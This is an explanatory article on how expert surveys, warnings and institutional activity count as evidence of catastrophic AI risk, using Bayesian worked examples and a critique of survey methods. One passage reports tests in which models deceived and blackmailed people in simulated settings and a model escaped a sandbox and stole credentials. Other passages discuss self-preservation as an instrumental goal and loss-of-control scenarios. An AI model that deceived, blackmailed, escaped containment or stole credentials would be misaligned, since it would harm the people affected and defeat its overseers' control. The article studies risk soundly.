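# Expert Opinion and Institutional Activity as Evidence of Catastrophic AI Risk

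## What it means for opinions and institutions to be evidence of risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Nobody can measure it from past frequencies, as insurers do with house fires, because no such catastrophe has happened. Researchers base their arguments about it on the behaviour of existing AI systems, theories of how more capable systems would act, and guesses about what companies and governments will do. Most people cannot check those arguments, so they try to judge how worried to be from who is worried and what organisations are doing.

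In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, echoed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), in the L.A. Times, described both warnings. The same month, AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published survey answers it had collected in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

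The companies' motives and the experts' agreement are both disputed, though an outsider who reads all this and hears that every large AI company has a safety team may find the evidence conclusive. The L.A. Times article mentions cynics who think the big companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that would keep new competitors out. The commentator Richard Hanania, looking at the same AI Impacts survey, asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with it. An expert consensus is usually safe to trust, but he thinks this field cannot agree on anything.

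### Which outcome a number refers to

Readers can't use a probability as evidence until they know what it is a probability of. In 2026, figures of about 10% circulated for at least four different things. Two were Hubinger's figure and the AI Impacts median. A third appeared in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its standing panel of AI experts. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported a fourth from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which appears to come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study that drew on 272 experts.

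| Who gave about 10% | For what outcome | By when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median respondent, AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | Portfolio |
| Hubinger ("more than 10%") | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | L.A. Times |
| Median expert on a forecasting panel | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2100, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
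| More than 270 experts | Over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Within five years, without further safeguards | NDTV |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. Extinction means that no living human remains. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way of regaining it, though people may survive and even live comfortably. Irreversible collapse means that humans survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. The AI Impacts question asked about extinction and disempowerment together, so a respondent who thinks extinction has a 2% chance and disempowerment without extinction has an 8% chance would answer 10%. A newspaper that reported this as "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" would overstate the respondent's estimate of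 extinction fivefold.

A death toll above some threshold is a different criterion. A plague that killed a billion people would meet a threshold of 10% of humanity, even though the survivors might recover within a few generations. An irreversible, gradual handover of decisions to machines would not meet it if nobody died. The choice of threshold can matter more than any other consideration. In the same survey of May and June 2026, the same Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a median probability of 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by that date, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Someone could therefore quote the survey accurately to portray these experts as either terrified or calm.

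People in the field often use the informal term "p(doom)" for someone's stated probability of extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists such figures for well-known people, from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that "doom" variously means existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Two people's figures may therefore differ partly because they mean different things by "doom".

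"Loss of control" is ambiguous in the same way. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes a strict form, from which recovery is impossible, from bounded forms that people can eventually reverse. In September 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The word "irreversible" puts his warning close to the strict form. The warning was still not a claim that everyone would die, although the headline referred to human extinction.

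Summaries can misstate a forecast's deadline as easily as its outcome. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but the summary box on the L.A. Times article has "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to roughly four.

### Opinions, institutions and warnings

The signals available to outsiders arise in different ways. A stated opinion answers a question such as the AI Impacts one, and the best answers give a number for a specific outcome by a specific date. The questioner chooses the timing and wording, so respondents need not feel strongly enough to raise the subject themselves.

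Institutional activity is what organisations fund, staff and do, such as setting up a safety team, a research programme or a government institute. It shows that somebody with a budget found the work worth funding, but not why, or how likely they thought catastrophe was. A company that thinks catastrophe has a 1% chance and one that thinks it has a 30% chance might both set up a safety team of the same size.

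Public warnings come from people who chose to speak. The best-known is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, whose signatories, including the heads of leading AI companies in 2023, called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no figure for the risk. One act can also belong to more than one category. Hubinger's post was both a warning and a stated opinion with a number. Financial Express, in *'AI could kill all humans'*, points out that the number was his own view and that Anthropic had not adopted it, so his employment there is no reason to count the estimate a second time as the company's.

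### Direct and testimonial evidence

Everything above is testimonial evidence, or close to it. Evidence is testimonial when the reason to think a belief is true is that certain people hold it, state it or act as if they held it. Direct evidence consists of arguments, experiments and incidents that bear on the risk itself. The Financial Express article contains both. Its direct evidence comes from tests in which Anthropic's researchers saw models deceive, and blackmail people in simulated settings, and from an experiment in which a model broke out of a simulated sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and stole credentials. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is testimony, presumably based partly on results like these.

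Direct evidence also has gaps. The experiments were controlled tests, and Hubinger himself called the risk from current models low. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step on the way to a catastrophe does not support the whole path. For example, a model's escape from a sandbox is evidence about containment, but it is very little evidence about whether people could stop the model afterwards, or whether humanity could recover if they failed.

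Expert testimony is evidence of risk because the people who give it may have seen and understood more direct evidence than the listener has. A listener who has already raised their estimate of the risk because of the sandbox experiment should therefore not raise it again by the full amount on hearing that a researcher is worried about the same experiment. Testimony adds most when the speaker knows things the listener cannot. For example, Financial Express reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that AI progress could extend to systems that improve themselves. Outsiders cannot inspect those results, so their evidence is Pachocki's statement, and how strong that evidence is depends on how likely he would be to write it if the results were unremarkable.

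### The likelihood ratio

Any signal is evidence of danger only to the extent that it is more likely to appear in a dangerous world than in a safe one. In a household that makes toast all day, a smoke alarm that goes off for both toast and fires gives almost no information about whether the house is on fire.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal supports the view that the world is dangerous. It is the probability of the signal if the world is dangerous, divided by its probability if the world is safe. If a prominent researcher would issue a public warning with 90% probability in a dangerous world and 45% in a safe one, the ratio is 2. A rarer event, such as the resignation of one particular employee, might have a 2% probability in a dangerous world and 1% in a safe one, which also gives a ratio of 2. How striking or unusual an event is does not by itself change its strength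 as evidence.

The two examples differ in how reassuring it is when the signal doesn't appear. If the warning never comes, the ratio for its absence is 10% over 55%, or about 0.18, which is fairly strong reassurance. If the employee does not resign, the ratio is 98% over 99%, or about 0.99, which is almost no reassurance. Anyone who would be alarmed by a signal has to be at least slightly reassured by its absence, and these probabilities determine by how much.

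Most disputes about expert warnings concern one half of this fraction. People who suspect marketing or a wish to shut out competitors think companies would talk about extinction even in a safe world, which raises the bottom number and pushes the ratio towards 1. Tim Harford, in a *Financial Times* column of September 2026, lists other motives that have this effect: people make forecasts as small talk, to get attention, or to build a reputation. Incentives can also suppress warnings. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of playing down how powerful their systems may become. If he is right, either company would often make reassuring statements in a dangerous world too, so those statements should reassure people less than they seem to.

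### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule turns a likelihood ratio into a change of belief. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. Write H for the dangerous (high-risk) world, L for the safe (low-risk) world and E for the signal:

P(H given E) / P(L given E) = P(E given H) / P(E given L) × P(H) / P(L)

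The odds after the signal equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before it. Two people can therefore hear the same warning, assign it the same likelihood ratio, and still reach very different odds because they started with different ones.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied related reasoning to possible future events. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with top-ranked records in forecasting tournaments), and came up with 75 forecasting questions using simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how one event changes the probability of another. They wanted questions whose answers would be informative about the risk from AI, which rules out any question whose answer would be the same in a dangerous world and a safe one.

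### The two-world model

To turn changes in odds into changes in risk, the worked examples use a deliberately crude model with only two possible worlds. In the high-risk world AI causes a catastrophe with a probability of 30%. In the low-risk world the probability is 0.5%. "Catastrophe" here has the meaning in the AI Impacts question, extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The assessor does not know which world is the real one and starts with a credence (a degree of belief) of 10% in the high-risk world. The overall risk is the average of the two, weighted by credence:

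0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 3.45%, or about 3.5%

A signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds on the high-risk world from 1:9 to 2:9, a credence of 2/11, or about 18.2%. The overall risk becomes 0.182 × 30% + 0.818 × 0.5%, or about 5.9%. A signal with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds at 1:9 and the risk at 3.5%, however widely it is reported.

| Likelihood ratio of the signal | Credence in the high-risk world | Overall risk of catastrophe |
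|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 16.0% |

In this calculation, an outsider who learns that the median researcher puts the risk at 10% asks how much more likely researchers would be to give such answers in the high-risk world than in the low-risk one, then uses that ratio to update their own estimate. The 10% itself does not enter the calculation. The outsider could instead adopt the 10% outright, but that is a different policy, deference, and it needs its own defence.

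Many answers can agree closely and still give a ratio close to 1. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. But language models learn from human writing, which now includes the published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models would probably say about 10% whether the risk was high or low, so someone who already knows the surveys learns almost nothing from their answers. Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, and he leaves open whether some self-knowledge lies behind that. This possibility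 is a reason to put the ratio near 1 rather than exactly at 1.

All the starting numbers are round figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and nobody has estimated them from data. Because the risks in the two worlds are 30% and 0.5%, no signal, however strong, can move the overall risk outside that range. Someone who thinks the high-risk world carries an 80% chance of catastrophe would start with an overall risk of about 8%, and the same signal with a ratio of 2 would raise it to about 15%.

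The two risks also depend on how people respond to the danger. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. In their view, a technology can be very dangerous in itself while the risk to the world stays low because people act in time.

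## Deciding whose opinion should count

The risk from AI depends on what the technology can do and on how people respond to it, and few people know much about both. Someone who trains language models may have no special insight into how governments would react to an AI disaster, and a political scientist may not know how training works. Outsiders therefore have to decide who counts as an expert, and groups with a reasonable claim to expertise give estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of ten or more.

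### The argument from expert opinion

In August 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young published AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. "Existential" here covers both extinction and lasting disempowerment. The last of the ten arguments is expert opinion, and it has two premises:

1. AI researchers, expert forecasters, specialists in AI risk, social scientists from relevant fields and a few other groups are in the best position to judge the risk.
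2. The median members of these groups frequently give a substantial probability, for example 0.4% to 5%, to human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI.

The list states no conclusion. The obvious one is that the risk is substantial, but that follows only if the people best placed to judge the risk can judge it well enough for others to rely on them. AI Impacts itself raises the counterargument that most of these groups have not shown any skill at forecasting and that, as far as it knows, none has shown it for speculative events more than five years away.

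The second premise is also imprecise, since 5% is more than twelve times 0.4%. The wiki version, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, gives only the 5%. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objected that a 5% figure supports the claim that catastrophe is possible, while most of the arguments they hear are about whether the risk is below 20% or above 50%. The objection is fair. A 5% chance of extinction would justify great effort to prevent it, but someone who expects catastrophe can't cite these medians as support, because they contradict that view.

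A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong was surprised that readers of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* found expert opinion the least compelling of the ten. Another replied that AI experts have a terrible record because they mostly dismissed the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If that is right, it is a reason to trust AI researchers' forecasts less, but not to think the risk is low, since people who underestimated AI's progress may have underestimated its dangers too.

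### What each group knows and lacks

The first premise lumps together people who know very different things.

| Group | What its members tend to know | What they tend to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors | How people build and train models, and how models fail today | Time spent on the arguments about catastrophe; practice at forecasting |
| Safety specialists | The arguments about catastrophe, and experiments on deception and oversight | Independence from the belief that drew many of them to the field |
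| Trained forecasters | How to turn evidence into probabilities, with feedback from past questions | Technical depth; feedback on distant, unprecedented events |
| Company insiders | Unreleased models and internal results | Freedom to speak; distance from the company's interests |
| Social scientists | How states, markets and organisations behave under pressure | A good idea of what AI systems will be able to do |

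A single overall probability draws on all of this knowledge. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that AI systems become able to take control, a 20% chance that such systems would try, and a 30% chance that people would then fail to stop them. Multiplying these gives a 3% risk from this route to catastrophe. The researcher may know a lot about the first number and be guessing at the last. If that guess had been 90%, the total would have been 9%, and a reader who saw only the total could not tell that the difference came from a non-expert's opinion about politics.

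An assessor can reduce this problem by asking each group mainly about the part of the question it knows best. Company insiders are good sources on how capable the next systems will be, but social scientists are better sources on whether regulators would act after a warning. However, people rarely publish separate estimates for each part, so outsiders mostly have to work with overall estimates.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

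In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts without becoming an expert too. He compared the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. He listed five things a novice can examine: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

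Goldman also distinguished two kinds of expert. In the strong sense, experts hold many true beliefs about the main questions of their field and can work out answers to new ones. In a weaker sense, an expert is anyone who thoroughly knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. No one can currently verify strong expertise about AI catastrophe, because the right answers are not yet known. Weak expertise is easier to check. For example, an interviewer can ask a sceptic to explain the best case for worry, and a worried researcher to explain the best case against it.

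**Arguments.** Novices usually can't judge technical claims directly. Goldman thinks they can notice when one expert answers every point and the other doesn't, and can treat this as a sign of greater expertise. A sceptic who says that people could switch off a misbehaving AI should have a reply to the argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop them. Someone who says that a more intelligent AI would dominate humans, as humans dominate other animals, should have a reply to AI Impacts' remark that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. Goldman warns against relying on how quickly and smoothly people reply, because a skilled debater can sound quick and smooth without knowing more.

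Goldman gives two cases in which the number of people who agree can mislead. A guru's followers may believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour is no more credible when another person who heard it repeats it. Likewise, a hundred researchers who took their view of AI risk from one famous essay add little evidence beyond the essay itself.

**Credentials.** Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award, both warn that AI could endanger civilisation. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, puts the risk near zero. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and facts those authorities consider fundamental. No degree or prize certifies that anyone is good at estimating the chance of human extinction, because that task, unlike machine learning, has no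 such methods.

Experts' interests can favor either overstating or understating the risk. A safety researcher's grants may depend on the risk seeming large, and the value of a company employee's shares may depend on it seeming manageable. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is therefore more informative than one that serves them, whichever side the speaker is on.

A long record of correct forecasts would be the best evidence that someone's opinion should count, but no one has such a record for AI catastrophes. Assessors have to use records on other questions, such as how fast AI will improve, and hope that the skill carries over.

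The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* gives policymakers a similar list of questions. It argues that people without technical knowledge can appraise experts only through everyday social judgement about whom to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of Goldman's approach, doubts that novices can reliably reach a better-justified view this way. The doubt seems especially strong for AI risk, where credentials conflict and track records are missing. A novice who can't tell which side is more reliable should change their estimate only slightly, rather than adopt the number given by the side that argued better.

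### Experience without feedback

Long experience is another common reason to trust someone's judgement. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, explains when that trust is justified. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, and Klein had studied the successes of skilled professionals. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition is trustworthy only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice and feedback.

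Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, because sick infants show early signs and the nurses had seen many sick infants. The experts the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied over fifteen years did not meet them. They were highly educated and experienced, but their long-term forecasts of political events were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think this is because large-scale history is too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

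AI catastrophe meets neither condition. Nobody has seen one, so nobody has learned which early signs precede it, and human extinction would leave no one to learn from the mistake. Feedback from smaller events can also mislead. If companies take precautions after researchers warn of a danger, and nothing happens, the researchers can't easily tell whether the precautions worked or the danger was imaginary. Confidence doesn't make up for missing feedback. Kahneman and Klein found that people often feel sure of intuitions that have no skill behind them, and this applies equally to veteran engineers who are certain that AI is harmless and those who are certain that it will kill everyone.

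Professionals can also be skilled in one part of their work and much less so in another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. Machine-learning researchers get quick feedback on their guesses about whether a training run will fail, and safety researchers on whether a safeguard will survive an attack. Their hunches about those things deserve weight, but that is not a reason to give the same weight to their hunches about the fate of humanity.

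The conditions apply to intuition, but not all expert judgement is intuitive. An astronomer can predict that an asteroid will hit the Earth without having seen an impact, because the calculation uses well-tested physics. Researchers have no comparably tested theory of how advanced AI systems will behave. Arguments about AI risk can still be good, but their strength depends on the reasoning and experiments behind them much more than on the speaker's years in the field.

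### Are the least worried also the least informed?

It seems natural to give more weight to researchers who have studied the arguments about catastrophe than to those who haven't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides relevant survey data. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also contacted PhD students, professional connections and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which funded the survey. About 10% replied, or 111 people. Academics made up 66% of respondents, people in industry 16% and safety researchers 9%.

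Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine-learning terms and four AI safety terms, and then their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The average scores on four of the statements were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
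|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Many respondents did not know basic safety terms. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Those least familiar with the safety terms were the least concerned. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

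Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but his data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The group of safety researchers was also tiny, since all nine of their average scores are multiples of one seventh, as they would be if only seven people had answered.

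The measure of knowledge is also biased. Safety researchers popularised these terms, so knowing them partly shows that someone belongs to that community. A person who hears the argument, finds it weak and forgets its name counts as uninformed. Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms. A sceptic could use the same survey to argue that worry comes from not knowing how AI systems work.

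One part of the survey could have shown cause and effect. Respondents read one of four passages, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the result is little evidence of what months of study would do.

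Agreeing that researchers should be concerned is also different from giving a high probability of catastrophe. In the full sample, 77% agreed with the statement about concern and 43% agreed that the risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

### Does knowledge produce concern, or concern produce specialists?

Safety specialists may be worried because they have studied the arguments, or they may have studied the arguments because they were already worried. Both are probably true to some extent, and a survey that questions everyone once can't separate them. Researchers would need data such as these:

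- **Opinions before and after.** Ask a large group of students for their estimates before they meet the arguments, then follow them for several years, including those who lose interest.
- **Random places on a course.** When a safety course has too many applicants, allocate places by lottery and compare the winners with the losers a year later. If both groups started at a median of 5% and only the winners rose to 15%, the course caused the change.
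- **People who did not choose the subject.** Interview engineers whose employers moved them to safety work for unrelated reasons.
- **A fairer test of knowledge.** Replace ratings of familiar terms with questions on the arguments, the counterarguments and the machine learning.

Even a successful lottery would show only that the course persuades people, and a one-sided course could persuade them of something false. The study should therefore also offer a course taught by sceptics and test which changes of opinion last once students have heard both sides.

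A survey from February 2026 shows how high estimates can be in a group that people join mostly because they are worried. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which is the top of the range AI Impacts gives as an example of expert groups' medians.

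Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% has little reason to build a career on it and is unlikely to be invited to events about it. People who worry mainly about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and tend not to attend them. The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leans towards concern. One critic guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety, and complained that attendees had received influential memos before the poll. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. The poll question also did not specify AI as the cause, and at least one respondent counted nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

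This filter explains why nobody answered below 5%, but not why answers ran as high as 95%. These people know much the same arguments, so their disagreement suggests that knowing the arguments does not determine a person's estimate.

The choice of organisations matters even among specialists. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% overall, 70% among the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI, and 26% among those who named another employer.

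Another survey from around the same time reached 75 specialists at a wider range of organisations, only one of whom listed MIRI as an employer. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, even though the survey also counted deliberate misuse. The format may have contributed to the low median, since respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%.

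### Sceptics choose their work too

Selection also affects who works on making AI more powerful. A researcher who believes there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone would find it hard to spend a career making it more capable. Over time, capability teams are likely to lose some worried members to safety work or resignation and keep the unworried ones. Field's results fit this pattern, since respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI sooner. But building AI might also make people less worried, because they understand it better or have a stake in it. Some worried people join capability teams anyway, hoping to make the work safer.

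Most machine-learning authors chose their field for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, so they are less selected for their views on it than safety leaders or capability teams are. But many of them have hardly thought about the risk.

The two-world model shows how much selection can matter. Suppose an assessor observes that most safety specialists are worried. If their studies made them worried, the chance of this observation might be 90% in the high-risk world and 30% in the low-risk world. The likelihood ratio would be 3, and the overall risk would rise from 3.5% to 7.9%. If only worried people become specialists, the chance is 90% in both worlds, the ratio is 1 and the risk stays at 3.5%. An assessor who finds the two explanations equally likely averages the chances for each world, which gives 90% in the high-risk world and 60% in the low-risk world, a ratio of 1.5 and a risk of 4.7%.

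Evidence from an unworried capability team needs the same correction. If its members were calm entirely because of what they know, and the percentages were reversed, the ratio would be one third and the risk would fall to 1.6%. If selection is an equally likely explanation, the ratio is two thirds and the risk falls only to 2.5%. An assessor who observes both groups and treats them as separate pieces of evidence multiplies 1.5 by two thirds, which gives 1 and returns the risk to 3.5%.

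## Reading surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of machine-learning authors avoid much of the selection bias that comes with asking safety specialists. The longest-running is AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Newspapers tend to report each round as a single number. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 5% chance to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and in 2024 the median was 10%. How strong such a number is as evidence depends on whom the organisers invited, who answered, what the questions were, and how the organisers summarised the answers.

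### The invitation list

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. For the 2023 survey, the organisers collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six leading venues, five conferences and one journal, and emailed the 92% for whom they found addresses. This is a strong design because the organisers did not have to decide who counts as an expert, and nobody could join by volunteering. The 2022 survey had gone to a random half of the researchers who had published at only two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Widening the list made little difference, since the 2023 respondents who had published at those two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample.

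A list of authors can include both a student with one paper and a professor with two hundred. This difference in seniority seems to matter less than one might expect, because it had little effect on the probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes.

The list has a more serious gap. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 round, for which AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, the paper says its sample probably contains too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at these venues. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the views of people who have seen unreleased models. Nobody knows whether this raises or lowers the median. The answers were also about 21 months old when AI Impacts published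 them in September 2026.

### Who answered

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who don't answer a survey would have answered differently from those who do. AI Impacts received responses from 17% of the people it contacted in 2022 and 15% in 2023. In 2024 it received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

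AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods defends the 2023 survey's response rate as normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the rate was unusually low, but it doesn't show that the bias was small, because a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample if worried people are more likely to answer.

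The size of the bias follows from a simple relation:

odds of worry in the sample = odds of worry among those invited × (response rate of the worried / response rate of the rest)

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If people with that opinion were 1.38 times (58/42) as likely to respond as everyone else, the people invited were split evenly, and any stronger bias would put their true median below 5%. With an overall response rate of 15%, an even split would mean that 17.4% of those with that opinion responded and 12.6% of the rest did. Gaps of this size are common. In the 2023 round, women responded at 66% of the average rate, and people with a first degree from Asia at 84%.

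AI Impacts has several kinds of evidence that opinions about risk had little influence on who replied. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. Respondents received $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so sceptics did not leave in large numbers when they reached the questions about extinction. People with first degrees from Asia had higher median estimates for extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation probably lowered the overall result. Women were also underrepresented and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited.

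Demographic data show which kinds of people did not answer, but not what they think. Some recipients knew Grace's name, and the invitation linked to earlier rounds. In 2022 AI Impacts tried several combinations of logos and affiliations and saw no systematic effect on response rates, but it says this was not a careful experiment. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Twelve people used it, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that motive is.

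The best test for selection bias uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts found that the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5% among those who answered "very little" or "a little". At most, these answers meant that the topic had come up in conversation a few times. People who care a great deal about AI risk therefore cannot have produced the overall median by responding in large numbers.

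This result makes it more likely that 5% represents the opinion of ordinary AI researchers. But it also means that people who said they had hardly considered the question gave the same answer as the whole sample, so the survey is weaker evidence for an outsider who hoped to rely on people who had studied the arguments.

Paying researchers more could make the surveys more informative. In an online discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter proposed inviting 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering each about $100. If 40% replied, the sample would be 1,600, and the margin of error from chance on a result near 50% would be about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for 2,778 people. The organisers would lose little precision and would have to guess the views of about 60% of the people invited instead of 85%. AI Impacts also suggests paying some respondents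 much more than $50 and measuring how the answers change.

Without such a test, the median is less reliable than the finding that many researchers are worried. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general extinction question put the probability at 10% or higher. Even if these researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others, their share among everyone invited would be about 23%.

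### An audience that chose itself

Before a public event at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers. The median was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The audience's median was also well above the 25% median among the safety leaders who attended the Summit on Existential Security.

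Self-selection probably explains much of this, but the study lists other differences. The organisers added the word "unimpeded" in brackets to the question. They offered ranges instead of letting people type a number, so answers of 42% and 58% both counted as 50%. More than two years had also passed since the AI Impacts survey, and AI had improved a lot. These data don't show how much of the gap each difference caused. Still, a poll that people join because the subject interests them could easily be distorted this much, whether it takes place in a lecture hall or through a newsletter link.

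### How wording changes the answers

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction. One was about how good or bad the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" would be, assuming that it would exist at some point. AI Impacts defines this as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the other, AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three more direct questions.

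| What the 2023 question asked about | Number who answered | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

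Only about a quarter of respondents answered the 100-year question because AI Impacts gave the others one of two other versions. Some critics mistakenly thought the others had skipped it. AI Impacts argues that the similar results across the three versions show that the finding does not depend on the exact wording.

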